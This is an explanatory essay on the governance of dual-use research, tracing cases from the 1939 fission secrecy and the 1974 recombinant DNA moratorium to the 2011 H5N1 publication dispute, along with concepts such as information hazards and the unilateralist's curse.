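# Dual-use research of concern and the governance of curiosity-driven research, from biology to AI

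## Dual-use research of concern: definitions and who can restrict research

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. Much of science fits this definition. Knowing how a virus escapes the immune system, for example, helps people design vaccines but could also help someone design a worse virus. Nobody proposes special controls for most of this research, but scientists, funders, journals and governments have argued about whether a small part of it should go ahead at all. They have had this argument over nuclear fission, genetic engineering, influenza viruses, particle colliders and, more recently, artificial intelligence. In such cases, someone has to decide whether a laboratory may do the experiment, a funder may pay for it and a journal may publish it, given what other people could do with the result.

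Biologists and their regulators have worked out most of the vocabulary. "Dual use" began as an arms-control term for civilian technology with military applications. *Dual-use research of concern*, or DURC, is much narrower and covers only life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious, wide harm. Without the word "directly", the category would include most of microbiology. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) gives the official American definition, which covers only harm that a reviewer can reasonably anticipate on current understanding. A project can therefore start as ordinary biology and become DURC when it produces an unexpected result, so funders have to check progress reports as well as proposals.

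*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin. The disputes concern research that makes pathogens more dangerous. *Biosafety* means preventing accidental exposure or release, and *biosecurity* means preventing theft or deliberate misuse. A sealed, locked laboratory serves both purposes, but it cannot prevent the misuse of results published in a journal.

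### Three experiments

Three results published between 2001 and 2005 shaped the category. In the first, Australian researchers wanted to control wild mice with a virus that would make them infertile. Their altered mousepox virus killed the mice instead, including mice that a vaccine had fully protected against the ordinary strain. Mousepox does not endanger people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics called the 2001 paper a road map for terrorists. Attention to the paper increased again after the anthrax letters that October, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*.

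In 2002 the virologist Eckard Wimmer and colleagues made infectious poliovirus without a natural sample, to show that a live virus could be produced by chemistry alone. Their virus was weaker than the wild one. Dave Weldon, a member of Congress, introduced a resolution criticizing the publication, but it did not pass. Many scientists replied that the experiment's success had been a foregone conclusion.

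In 2005, a team led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed at least 50 million people, to learn why it was so deadly. The rebuilt virus was highly lethal in mice. Some scientists thought it reckless to bring back an extinct pandemic strain, while others valued what researchers could learn from it about future pandemics. A new federal advisory board supported publication.

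Both sides of the mousepox dispute relied on the fact that specialists could have predicted the result. In the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a committee of the US National Academies thought the paper revealed little, since the techniques were already in the literature, and usefully warned defenders that vaccination might fail. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that another group at the researchers' Australian institution thought the experiment should not have been attempted, because its result was predictable. These views are compatible, since it can be sensible to publish an unnecessary experiment once it has been done. But a reviewer can prevent an unnecessary experiment only before it starts, and in this case the question of misuse arose only after the researchers had their result.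 They then consulted colleagues about whether to submit the paper. The journal's reviewers and editors raised no concern about misuse.

### The Fink report and the seven outcomes

The 2004 volume is usually called the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. The committee found that existing rules might well protect laboratory workers and the environment from dangerous organisms, but did not address the misuse of knowledge. No national or international body had the authority to weigh a proposed experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before the work began.

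The National Research Council committee proposed screening research at several stages. Researchers would say on a form whether their project fell into one of seven classes of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. The local biosafety committee, which about 400 institutions already had for genetic engineering, would review the project first and pass hard cases to a national committee at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research. Journals would screen the resulting papers. The committee preferred self-governance to regulation for much of this, arguing that the judgements are qualitative, differ from case to case and need expert knowledge. It also admitted that the scheme would not stop a determined individual, and that it would offer little protection unless other countries adopted something similar.

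The committee also proposed a standing board of leading scientists and security experts, to be called the National Science Advisory Board for Biodefense. The government set it up in 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), with up to 25 voting members who advise the Department of Health and Human Services. The board can recommend changes to a paper or recommend against publishing it, but it cannot order either.

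NSABB also wrote a definition of DURC, which the US government adapted for its policy of March 2012. That policy applies to research which the government funds or conducts and which passes a two-part test. The project must involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, among them Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. It must also produce, aim to produce or be reasonably likely to produce at least one of seven outcomes:

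1. making the agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness, without a clinical or agricultural justification;
3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a host population more susceptible to it;
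7. creating or bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent on the list.

Neither mousepox virus nor poliovirus is among the 15 agents, so of the three experiments that gave rise to the category, the policy would have covered only the 1918 reconstruction. A short list does let researchers tell whether the policy applies to their work. But Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, judged that the concept had failed in its purpose of clearly identifying which work needs more scrutiny, and Lewis and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw such a line sharply in biology. The current *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps nearly the same seven outcomes but drops the list of agents.

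### Five parties that can say no

A project passes through several hands between the first idea and the printed paper, and each party sees something different.

| Party | What it sees | When it acts | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The idea, the technical detail, surprises as they happen | From the start | Drop or redesign the work, or keep a result private |
| Institution | The protocol, the staff, the laboratory | Before the work and during it | Refuse approval, demand stronger precautions |
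| Funder | The proposal and the progress reports | Before the award and at each report | Attach conditions, refuse or end the grant |
| Journal | The finished manuscript | After the work | Reject the paper or ask for cuts |
| State | What the others report, plus intelligence about threats | At any stage | Classify the work, pass laws, control dangerous materials |

The researcher knows the most about the project and also has the most to lose by stopping it. As Lewis and colleagues point out, universities seldom give tenure for papers that researchers withhold. The institution has some distance from the project but still knows it well. HHS, the US health department, gave this familiarity as its reason for placing the main responsibility on institutions when it introduced a policy for them in 2014. Neither the researcher nor the institution is likely to know much about who might want to misuse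 the result. Security officials may know this, but they often can't judge the science.

Funders have the widest choice of measures. Under the 2012 policy, a federal agency first tries milder measures, such as a different research design, stricter containment, or an agreement about how and when to communicate the findings. If those are not enough, it considers whether to request voluntary redaction, classify the research, or withhold funding. These measures apply only to research the agency funds, so privately funded laboratories do not go through this review.

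Journals review research late in the process. By the time a manuscript arrives, its authors have often discussed the work with colleagues or presented early results at a meeting, which is why the Fink committee wanted review to start much sooner. Editors of four leading life-science journals had issued a joint statement on dual-use research in February 2003, but a rejected author can still submit to another journal.

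The state can compel researchers to comply, but American policy has long relied on classification alone to restrict basic research. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the products of federally funded fundamental research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible, and formal classification was the means of control where national security required it. The National Research Council committee endorsed the directive and opposed creating an intermediate category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology. It expected the vagueness of that category to scare scientists away from biodefence work, which it considered a greater danger than the occasional careless publication.

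### Information hazards

Journals, and states that classify research, restrict information rather than organisms or equipment. The risk they address is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several forms. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a *data hazard*, because a misuser needs the details themselves. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that can enable harm even without details. For example, a capable team that knows a fission bomb is possible can work out the rest. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points out a danger that is already public, because an adversary with many options benefits from learning which ones experts fear most.

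These differences determine what redaction can achieve. Some critics of the mousepox paper wanted its methods section cut, which would address a data hazard. But if the Fink committee was right that the techniques were common knowledge, the hazard was the idea that such a virus could overcome vaccination, and readers would have learned it from the paper even without the methods.

Secrecy can also cause harm. An adversary who notices that something is being concealed may infer that it is worth having. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins did not neutralize, and with the journal's agreement they withheld its genetic sequence. According to Lewis and colleagues, the restriction sharply reduced the number of groups that could work on a countermeasure, and when other laboratories eventually obtained strains of the organism, their tests contradicted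 the original findings about the antitoxins. The restriction had therefore delayed the correction of an alarming claim.

The risk of publishing a finding depends largely on who is likely to misuse it. If the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, they probably know the finding already or will soon discover it, so publication mostly helps defenders. But when they are many and unskilled, even an easy discovery may be one that most of them would never make alone. Lewis and colleagues add that a finding is more hazardous the harder it is to obtain and the fewer other things misusers still need.

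### The unilateralist's curse

So far the reviewer has had one project to consider, but usually several laboratories could reach the same result, and each can release it without the others' consent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many releases even when everyone means well. Each laboratory estimates the value of releasing the result, and each estimate contains some random error. If release is in fact harmful, it will still happen if even one laboratory overestimates its value by enough.

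Suppose ten laboratories hold a result that is harmful to release, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one releases it. With twenty laboratories, this rises to about 64%. In general, with *N* laboratories and an error probability *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

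The calculation assumes that laboratories make independent judgements, but in practice their researchers read the same papers and train in the same places. If their judgements agreed perfectly, the chance of at least one release among ten laboratories would fall back to 5%, the same as for one. An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a mistaken belief shared across the field leads all ten to err, and that otherwise each laboratory errs independently about 1% of the time. The risk for any single laboratory is still 5%, but the chance of at least one release is roughly 14%.

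Correlated errors make a lone dissenter rarer, but they also make a vote among the ten laboratories a less reliable remedy. With independent errors, the chance that six or more misjudge together and carry the vote is about three in a million. With the shared belief, it is at least 4%. A field whose members all think alike therefore gains more from an outside reviewer than from another internal one.

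Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a laboratory that suspects it is in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The parties can pool their reasoning, or defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can discount its own estimate, because its decision only matters if it is the most optimistic of the group. In their model, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated value is above zero, whereas each of four decision-makers should wait until the estimate exceeds zero by one standard deviation of the error.

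Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. Much of what is now considered progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries, and it is not clear that history would have gone better had they conformed. They answer that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember, and that past societies were perhaps so deferential that a push towards independence did them good. Neither answer settles the matter. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, starts from this objection and defends acting alone. The objection seems weaker for hazardous results than for unpopular opinions, because others can argue with a wrong opinion, but nobody can take back a published sequence.

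Conversely, where any one party can block a project, the most pessimistic judgement prevails. If each of the five parties in the table had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing a good project, about 23% of good projects would be blocked. In practice a refusal is seldom final, since researchers can try another funder or journal, but this also gives harmful projects more chances of approval.

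### Motive and effect

Well-meant errors are enough to produce the unilateralist's curse, and the 2012 definition of DURC depends on what the results could do. Neither depends on why anyone wanted the work done, so both can apply to *curiosity-driven research*, meaning research whose main appeal is intellectual interest, whatever uses it may later have. A physicist or biologist who only wants to understand something may feel that rules about weapons are for other people. The National Research Council committee gave the germ theory of disease as a counterexample, since it led to better sanitation and hygiene in the nineteenth century and the deliberate development of disease as a weapon in the twentieth.

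Research projects also usually have more than one motive. The reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus answered an old scientific puzzle and offered help against the next pandemic. In such a project, a student may care about the puzzle, a funder about vaccines and a university about prestige, and grant applicants will naturally emphasize whichever reason the funder rewards. A reviewer who sorted projects into "curious" and "practical" would therefore mostly be sorting them by how their applications were written.

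Motive does affect the assessment of benefits. If the main gain from an experiment is understanding, the reviewer has to decide how much that understanding is worth, and defenders of free inquiry would value it highly. Motive also affects the alternatives. A team that needs a particular vaccine may have only one way to develop it, while a researcher driven by curiosity can often find a safer question that is just as interesting.

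## Nuclear fission in 1939 and recombinant DNA in 1974: scientists restrain themselves

Two of the best-known attempts by scientists to restrain their own field ended differently. In 1939 a few physicists asked their colleagues not to publish certain measurements of nuclear fission. They failed within weeks, though a similar plan worked a year later. In 1974 a committee of molecular biologists asked researchers everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and everyone did. People who favour self-governance in science usually cite the 1974 case. How far it supports them depends on whether the biologists succeeded because they handled their problem better than the physicists did or because their problem was easier.

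### Szilard's appeal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear secrecy before anyone knew of fission. In 1933 he wondered whether a particle could make a nucleus emit two more particles, each of which would do the same to another nucleus, creating a chain reaction. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money from the patent.

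News that neutrons can split uranium nuclei reached New York in January 1939. Nobody yet knew whether fission released new neutrons, or how many. If each fission causes two others, eighty doublings turn one fission into about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. But many neutrons escape or are absorbed by other nuclei, so a chain reaction is possible only if each fission releases enough to make up for the losses.

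Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about this. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely outcome and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris could make the same measurement. The appeal was weak, because Szilard said he was writing only so that Joliot would understand a cable he might send later. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but did not ask for secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

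The Columbia physicists had by then found the same thing. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to wait. Once he learned of the French note, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission.

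On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban, cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would submit their papers as usual, so that journals could certify who had come first, but the journals would delay printing them until it was certain that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted it could work.

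Joliot cabled back that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned only delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect of fission. Joliot published anyway. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth 1945), the official American account of the bomb project, gives only one apparent reason, an early letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart found several more in the recollections of Joliot's colleagues. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His group expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and it needed to publish first to attract money for reactors. It also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, which as far as it knew was the idea of two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Even if everyone did, the group thought, the manuscripts would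 probably reach Germany.

Weart found that only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, though the French believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question. On 22 April *Nature* published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was more alarming than the true figure of about 2.5. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and in Germany the authorities received two separate letters. The plan to withhold results was vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, since any one laboratory could release the result even if all the others held it back.

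### Voluntary censorship in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the United States, which was still neutral, mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to organize secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. The only response he got came in April 1940 from an admiral attending as an observer, who suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

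Szilard had already started doing this one paper at a time. In February he asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Carbon seemed the only practical material for slowing neutrons in a reactor, but it would work only if it absorbed very few of them, and they found that it did. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, but he gave way when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, made the same request. In May Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Then in June two Berkeley physicists, who had not connected their work with fission, published a discovery that was the essential first step towards making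 the element Turner had predicted. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin turned this patchwork into a system. Through the National Research Council, he asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission that it might be unwise to print. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, Weart to about the beginning of June. Breit mailed each paper to a small subcommittee and then told the editor whether to publish, though compliance was voluntary. He expected the withheld papers to appear eventually with their original dates, so that their authors would still get credit. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to him that six months earlier he would have opposed such a procedure, but that the country was now practically on a war footing. The journal published its withheld papers in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

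The carbon figure was probably the most valuable result the physicists withheld. German scientists measured carbon themselves later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is a reasonable guess, though the German programme had many other problems. The secrecy also misled French and British physicists. The French who fled to England were committed to heavy water, the British followed their lead, and both regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

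Readers could also learn something from what the journals stopped printing. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover spontaneous fission in 1940, looked through American journals in early 1942 for reactions to his work. He found that the field's leading physicists had stopped publishing on it, concluded that the Americans were working in secret, and wrote to Stalin that April to urge a Soviet bomb project. It is hard to say how much his letter mattered, because Soviet spies had been reporting on the British work since 1941. But Breit's censors could hide what carbon does to neutrons far more easily than they could hide that American physicists had stopped publishing. Letting more harmless papers through would have made the censorship less conspicuous, but it would also have led to more mistakes like the one from Berkeley.

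### "Technically sweet"

After the war, some of the same physicists had to decide whether to help build a far more powerful weapon. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, an advisory committee to the US Atomic Energy Commission considered a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb. Its chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The members unanimously opposed the programme, although they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon. Oppenheimer later said that they did not like the weapon.

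In 1954 he had to explain this at a hearing on his security clearance, where his opponents accused him of obstructing the project. The transcript, which Polenberg (2002) edited as *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, contains his remark that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with the thing only after the technical success. He was speaking of the hydrogen bomb, though he said the same had been true of the atomic bomb. Three days later he clarified that he meant the very different design that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found in 1951, which was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so one could also argue against wanting it.

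If this is accurate, the committee's moral objection lasted only until the design became technically appealing. That is discouraging for anyone who relies on scientists' self-restraint, because the people best able to judge a promising idea are also the most attracted to it. But Oppenheimer was defending himself, and a change in the technical facts gave him a respectable reason for having changed his mind. He also told the board that the United States probably could not have stopped the Soviet Union from developing the weapon.

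Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, paid little attention to the moral questions during the war until the work was almost finished. In October 1949 Teller showed him new ideas for the hydrogen bomb. They impressed him, but he refused to join after long conversations with Weisskopf, who wrote the 1939 cable. The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 changed his mind, before the sweet design existed. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe said that the earlier technical optimism had rested on a very shaky basis. He also told the board that he still felt he might have done the wrong thing by joining.

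### From one experiment to a moratorium

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was learning to join DNA from different sources, including a virus linked to tumours. Robert Pollack, a colleague at another laboratory, feared that such DNA could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium widely used in biology that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put the DNA into *E. coli*, but he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he postponed the work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. He also noticed that many people entering the field were biochemists who treated viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned the precautions microbiologists take. In January 1973 he organized a first, little-remembered meeting on laboratory hazards at the Asilomar conference centre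 in California.

That summer Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied and used it. Alarmed participants at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an annual research meeting, asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards in a letter that also appeared in *Science*. The Academy's president turned to Berg, who soon learned that his own restraint had achieved little, because other scientists were asking for the new materials to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *Doomsday*.

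Berg's committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The eleven signatories asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for careful thought about experiments with animal DNA in general. They also requested an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to test the hazards and write guidelines, and an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile research would suffer.

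Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that all of them observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar for four days, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. They concluded, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict rules. NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976.

The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. P1, the lowest physical level, required ordinary good practice. P2 added a few precautions, P3 required negative air pressure throughout the laboratory, and P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. The biological level depended on the bacteria. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain unlikely to colonize the human bowel. EK2 meant a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million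 should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 also required researchers to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more containment it needed, and a laboratory could sometimes trade physical containment (P) for biological containment (EK). Cloning random pieces of primate DNA, for example, required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Combining the two made sense because ten millilitres of dense culture can hold ten billion bacteria, and about a hundred of them would survive a spill at EK2. NIH prohibited experiments that seemed too dangerous at any level.

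All these levels rested on guesses, so the guidelines included a way to amend them. NIH loosened them in 1978 and several times afterwards, as experience suggested that the dangers were minimal. There was also some direct evidence from NIH researchers, who had put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus was.

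### Why the pause held in 1974

The difference between the two cases is better explained by how much one dissenter could undo than by the number of laboratories. Only two groups were making the decisive measurement in 1939, while more than two were planning recombinant DNA work in 1974. But a single published number ended the physicists' secret for everyone, so restraint did little good for any group unless all the others joined. If ten biology laboratories each carry the same small risk of an accident and nine of them stop, they remove nine tenths of the risk, whatever the tenth does.

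Rivalry was strong both times. Under Szilard's plan, the experiments continued, and each group had to trust the others to withhold their results. Berg's committee asked everyone to stop the same experiments at once, so nobody was supposed to get ahead. Cohen and Boyer signed the request, though they had more to lose from a pause than almost anyone. Joliot heard about Szilard's plan mainly from Szilard and Weisskopf, and his most eminent competitor wrote to him without mentioning secrecy. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them about it.

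The biologists could also see how their pause would end. They had a date for a meeting, a committee that would write rules, and a funder, NIH, that paid for most of the research and could cut off anyone who ignored the rules. The moratorium lasted about seven months. The 1939 delay was to last until there were no harmful consequences to fear, and with nuclear weapons that time might never have come.

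War is the hardest factor to assess. The prospect of war was Szilard's reason for secrecy, but it did not persuade Joliot. A year later, with France collapsing, American editors accepted much the same plan from Breit. By then he also had the backing of the National Research Council and a promise of eventual publication, so the war was not the only reason they agreed. The biologists of 1974 had no enemy to consider. If they had feared that a hostile country would use the seven months to overtake them, the pause probably would not have held so well.

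### Asilomar as a model

In 1974 Berg and his colleagues wrote about DNA spreading from laboratories by accident but did not discuss anyone spreading it on purpose. The Asilomar meeting also largely left deliberate misuse off its agenda. At the time this may have looked like a matter for diplomats, since the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, came into force a month after the meeting. But the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, was secretly building up a large weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and strict containment in American laboratories offered no protection against it.

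Scientists also decided which risks counted and who would discuss them, and nearly all the participants were scientists. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had no say until 1976, when Harvard planned a P3 laboratory there. The city council held public hearings, imposed a three-month halt on P3 and P4 experiments, later extended it, and appointed a board of citizens to study the question. The board recommended letting the research go ahead with some safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council made these law in February 1977. This law is an exception to the National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the legal controls legislators proposed in the 1970s became law, though the statement is true of Congress. The episode weakens a common argument for leaving such decisions to experts, since a lay board studied the evidence and reached a conclusion that most of the scientists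 could accept.

Defenders of Asilomar reply that it worked. The National Library of Medicine credits the scientists' caution with calming public fears. It judges that the moratorium slowed progress only briefly and that common rules later helped the field move faster. The narrow agenda may also have been necessary, since a four-day meeting that took on biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes as well would probably have settled nothing. Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists have to seek such agreements early, before researchers in companies dominate a field.

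Much of this is persuasive, but the outcome is weaker evidence than it looks. The experiments turned out to be fairly safe, as many scientists had expected, so the rules never had to contain a real catastrophe. Asilomar does show that a field can stop, agree on precautions and relax them as evidence comes in, which is valuable when the danger is an accident whose probability researchers can measure.

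The biologist Robert Sinsheimer worried about a different danger. In a 1978 essay, *The Presumptions of Science*, he asked whether some knowledge is "inopportune", meaning that people should not seek it until their institutions can handle it. One of his examples was an easier way to separate isotopes. Many governments and groups cannot make a uranium bomb because isotopes are hard to separate. Containment does not address this danger, because research done without any accident could still make the world more dangerous.

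The usual objections to Sinsheimer's argument are that nobody can predict where research will lead, that nobody deserves the authority to forbid it, and that someone else will do it anyway. The history of fission only partly supports the first objection. The chemists who discovered fission were not looking for a chain reaction, and no reviewer could have stopped them on that ground. But Szilard had recognized years earlier that a chain reaction would be dangerous if anyone found one. Sinsheimer's argument therefore seems strongest for a specific result whose harmful use is already obvious, such as cheap isotope separation, and weak as a reason to restrict open-ended exploration. Sinsheimer also asks scientists to give up more than the biologists did in 1974. The biologists knew they could probably resume their experiments within a year or two, while a researcher who waits for better institutions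 may wait for a whole career.

### Replacing the guidelines

About 300 people gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. This time the organizers made pathogen research and biological weapons one of the main themes, alongside artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and organisms meant for use outside the laboratory. Participants wrote separate appeals instead of agreeing on one set of rules. The field had become much larger and more commercial than it was in 1975, when 150 scientists could more or less speak for it.

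NIH plans to retire the guidelines that came out of the original meeting. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), released on 19 August, contains a draft policy for all laboratory biomedical research with biohazards. The present guidelines apply to a technique, so they can cover a harmless modified bacterium but not a naturally occurring pathogen. The draft covers natural agents that cause human disease, toxins, and genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, if the research poses a known or potential risk to human health.

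The draft still matches precautions to estimated risk but changes who decides. At present, a local biosafety committee needs NIH's approval to lower the containment level of any project. Under the draft, local committees could do this themselves for moderately dangerous agents, while NIH would still rule on first requests involving the most dangerous ones, according to NIH's table of the changes (2026). A single committee member could approve some low-risk work. In return, institutions would have to post incident reports on a public website and notify NIH of certain serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they learned of them, according to *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy* (2026), a summary by the research-training provider CITI Program.

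NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026) records that some microbiologists had asked for more autonomy for local biosafety officers and fewer federal approvals. The campaign group Biosafety Now had asked for rules that apply to everyone and have the force of law, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026). NIH's plan gave the microbiologists part of what they wanted and the campaigners more public reporting, but the policy would remain a condition of NIH funding. It would cover privately funded projects at any institution that receives NIH money, and a company that takes none could ignore it. The plan again mostly leaves out deliberate misuse, though NIH did ask for comments on how to address "any biosecurity challenges".

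The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The draft would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the rules that began at Asilomar will govern American laboratories until at least April 2027.

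## The 2011 bird flu papers: whether to publish

The rules that came out of Asilomar govern what happens inside a laboratory. In 2011 two influenza groups that had followed NIH's guidelines for dangerous pathogens obtained results that NSABB, the federal biosecurity board, thought should not be published in full. It wanted journals to publish the conclusions and restrict the details to vetted scientists. Four months later it reversed itself, and both papers appeared with their methods and data. The board had either overestimated the danger at first or lost the means to do anything about it.

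### What the two groups found

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that began infecting people in 1997, when 18 caught it and six died. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2012). Nearly all these people had caught the virus from poultry. Nobody knew whether it could ever spread easily from person to person.

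Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tried to learn which genetic changes would let H5N1 spread among mammals. The infectious-disease institute at NIH funded both groups. Each group identified such changes and reported an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals influenza researchers usually use as a model for people.

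It was less clear how dangerous these viruses were. Kawaoka's virus did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's virus spread less well than seasonal flu, and he later explained that it was lethal only when researchers put it directly into an animal's airways. Neither group could say how its virus would behave in people.

Fouchier made his result sound more alarming when he first announced it, in September 2011 at an influenza conference in Malta. He said there that someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid". Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that the speech caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials in Europe and America.

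### From redaction to full publication

Fouchier submitted his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to the British journal *Nature*. The US government asked NSABB to review both. The board decided unanimously that the harm from publishing them in full would exceed the benefits. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), issued on 20 December, relayed the board's advice that the papers should report the general conclusions but leave out methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted the idea hazard of publishing the conclusions but tried to remove the data hazard of publishing the methods.

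In a January article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members called this an unprecedented recommendation for the life sciences. It was only a request, but the editors agreed to wait. Health officials had tried once before to influence the publication of a worrying paper, on botulinum toxin in 2005, and the journal had published it anyway.

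On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium on research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. US agencies said they would observe it. Like the biologists of 1974, the researchers wanted to give governments time to think. But they also wrote that they needed to explain the benefits of their work, so they had largely made up their minds about its value before the discussion began.

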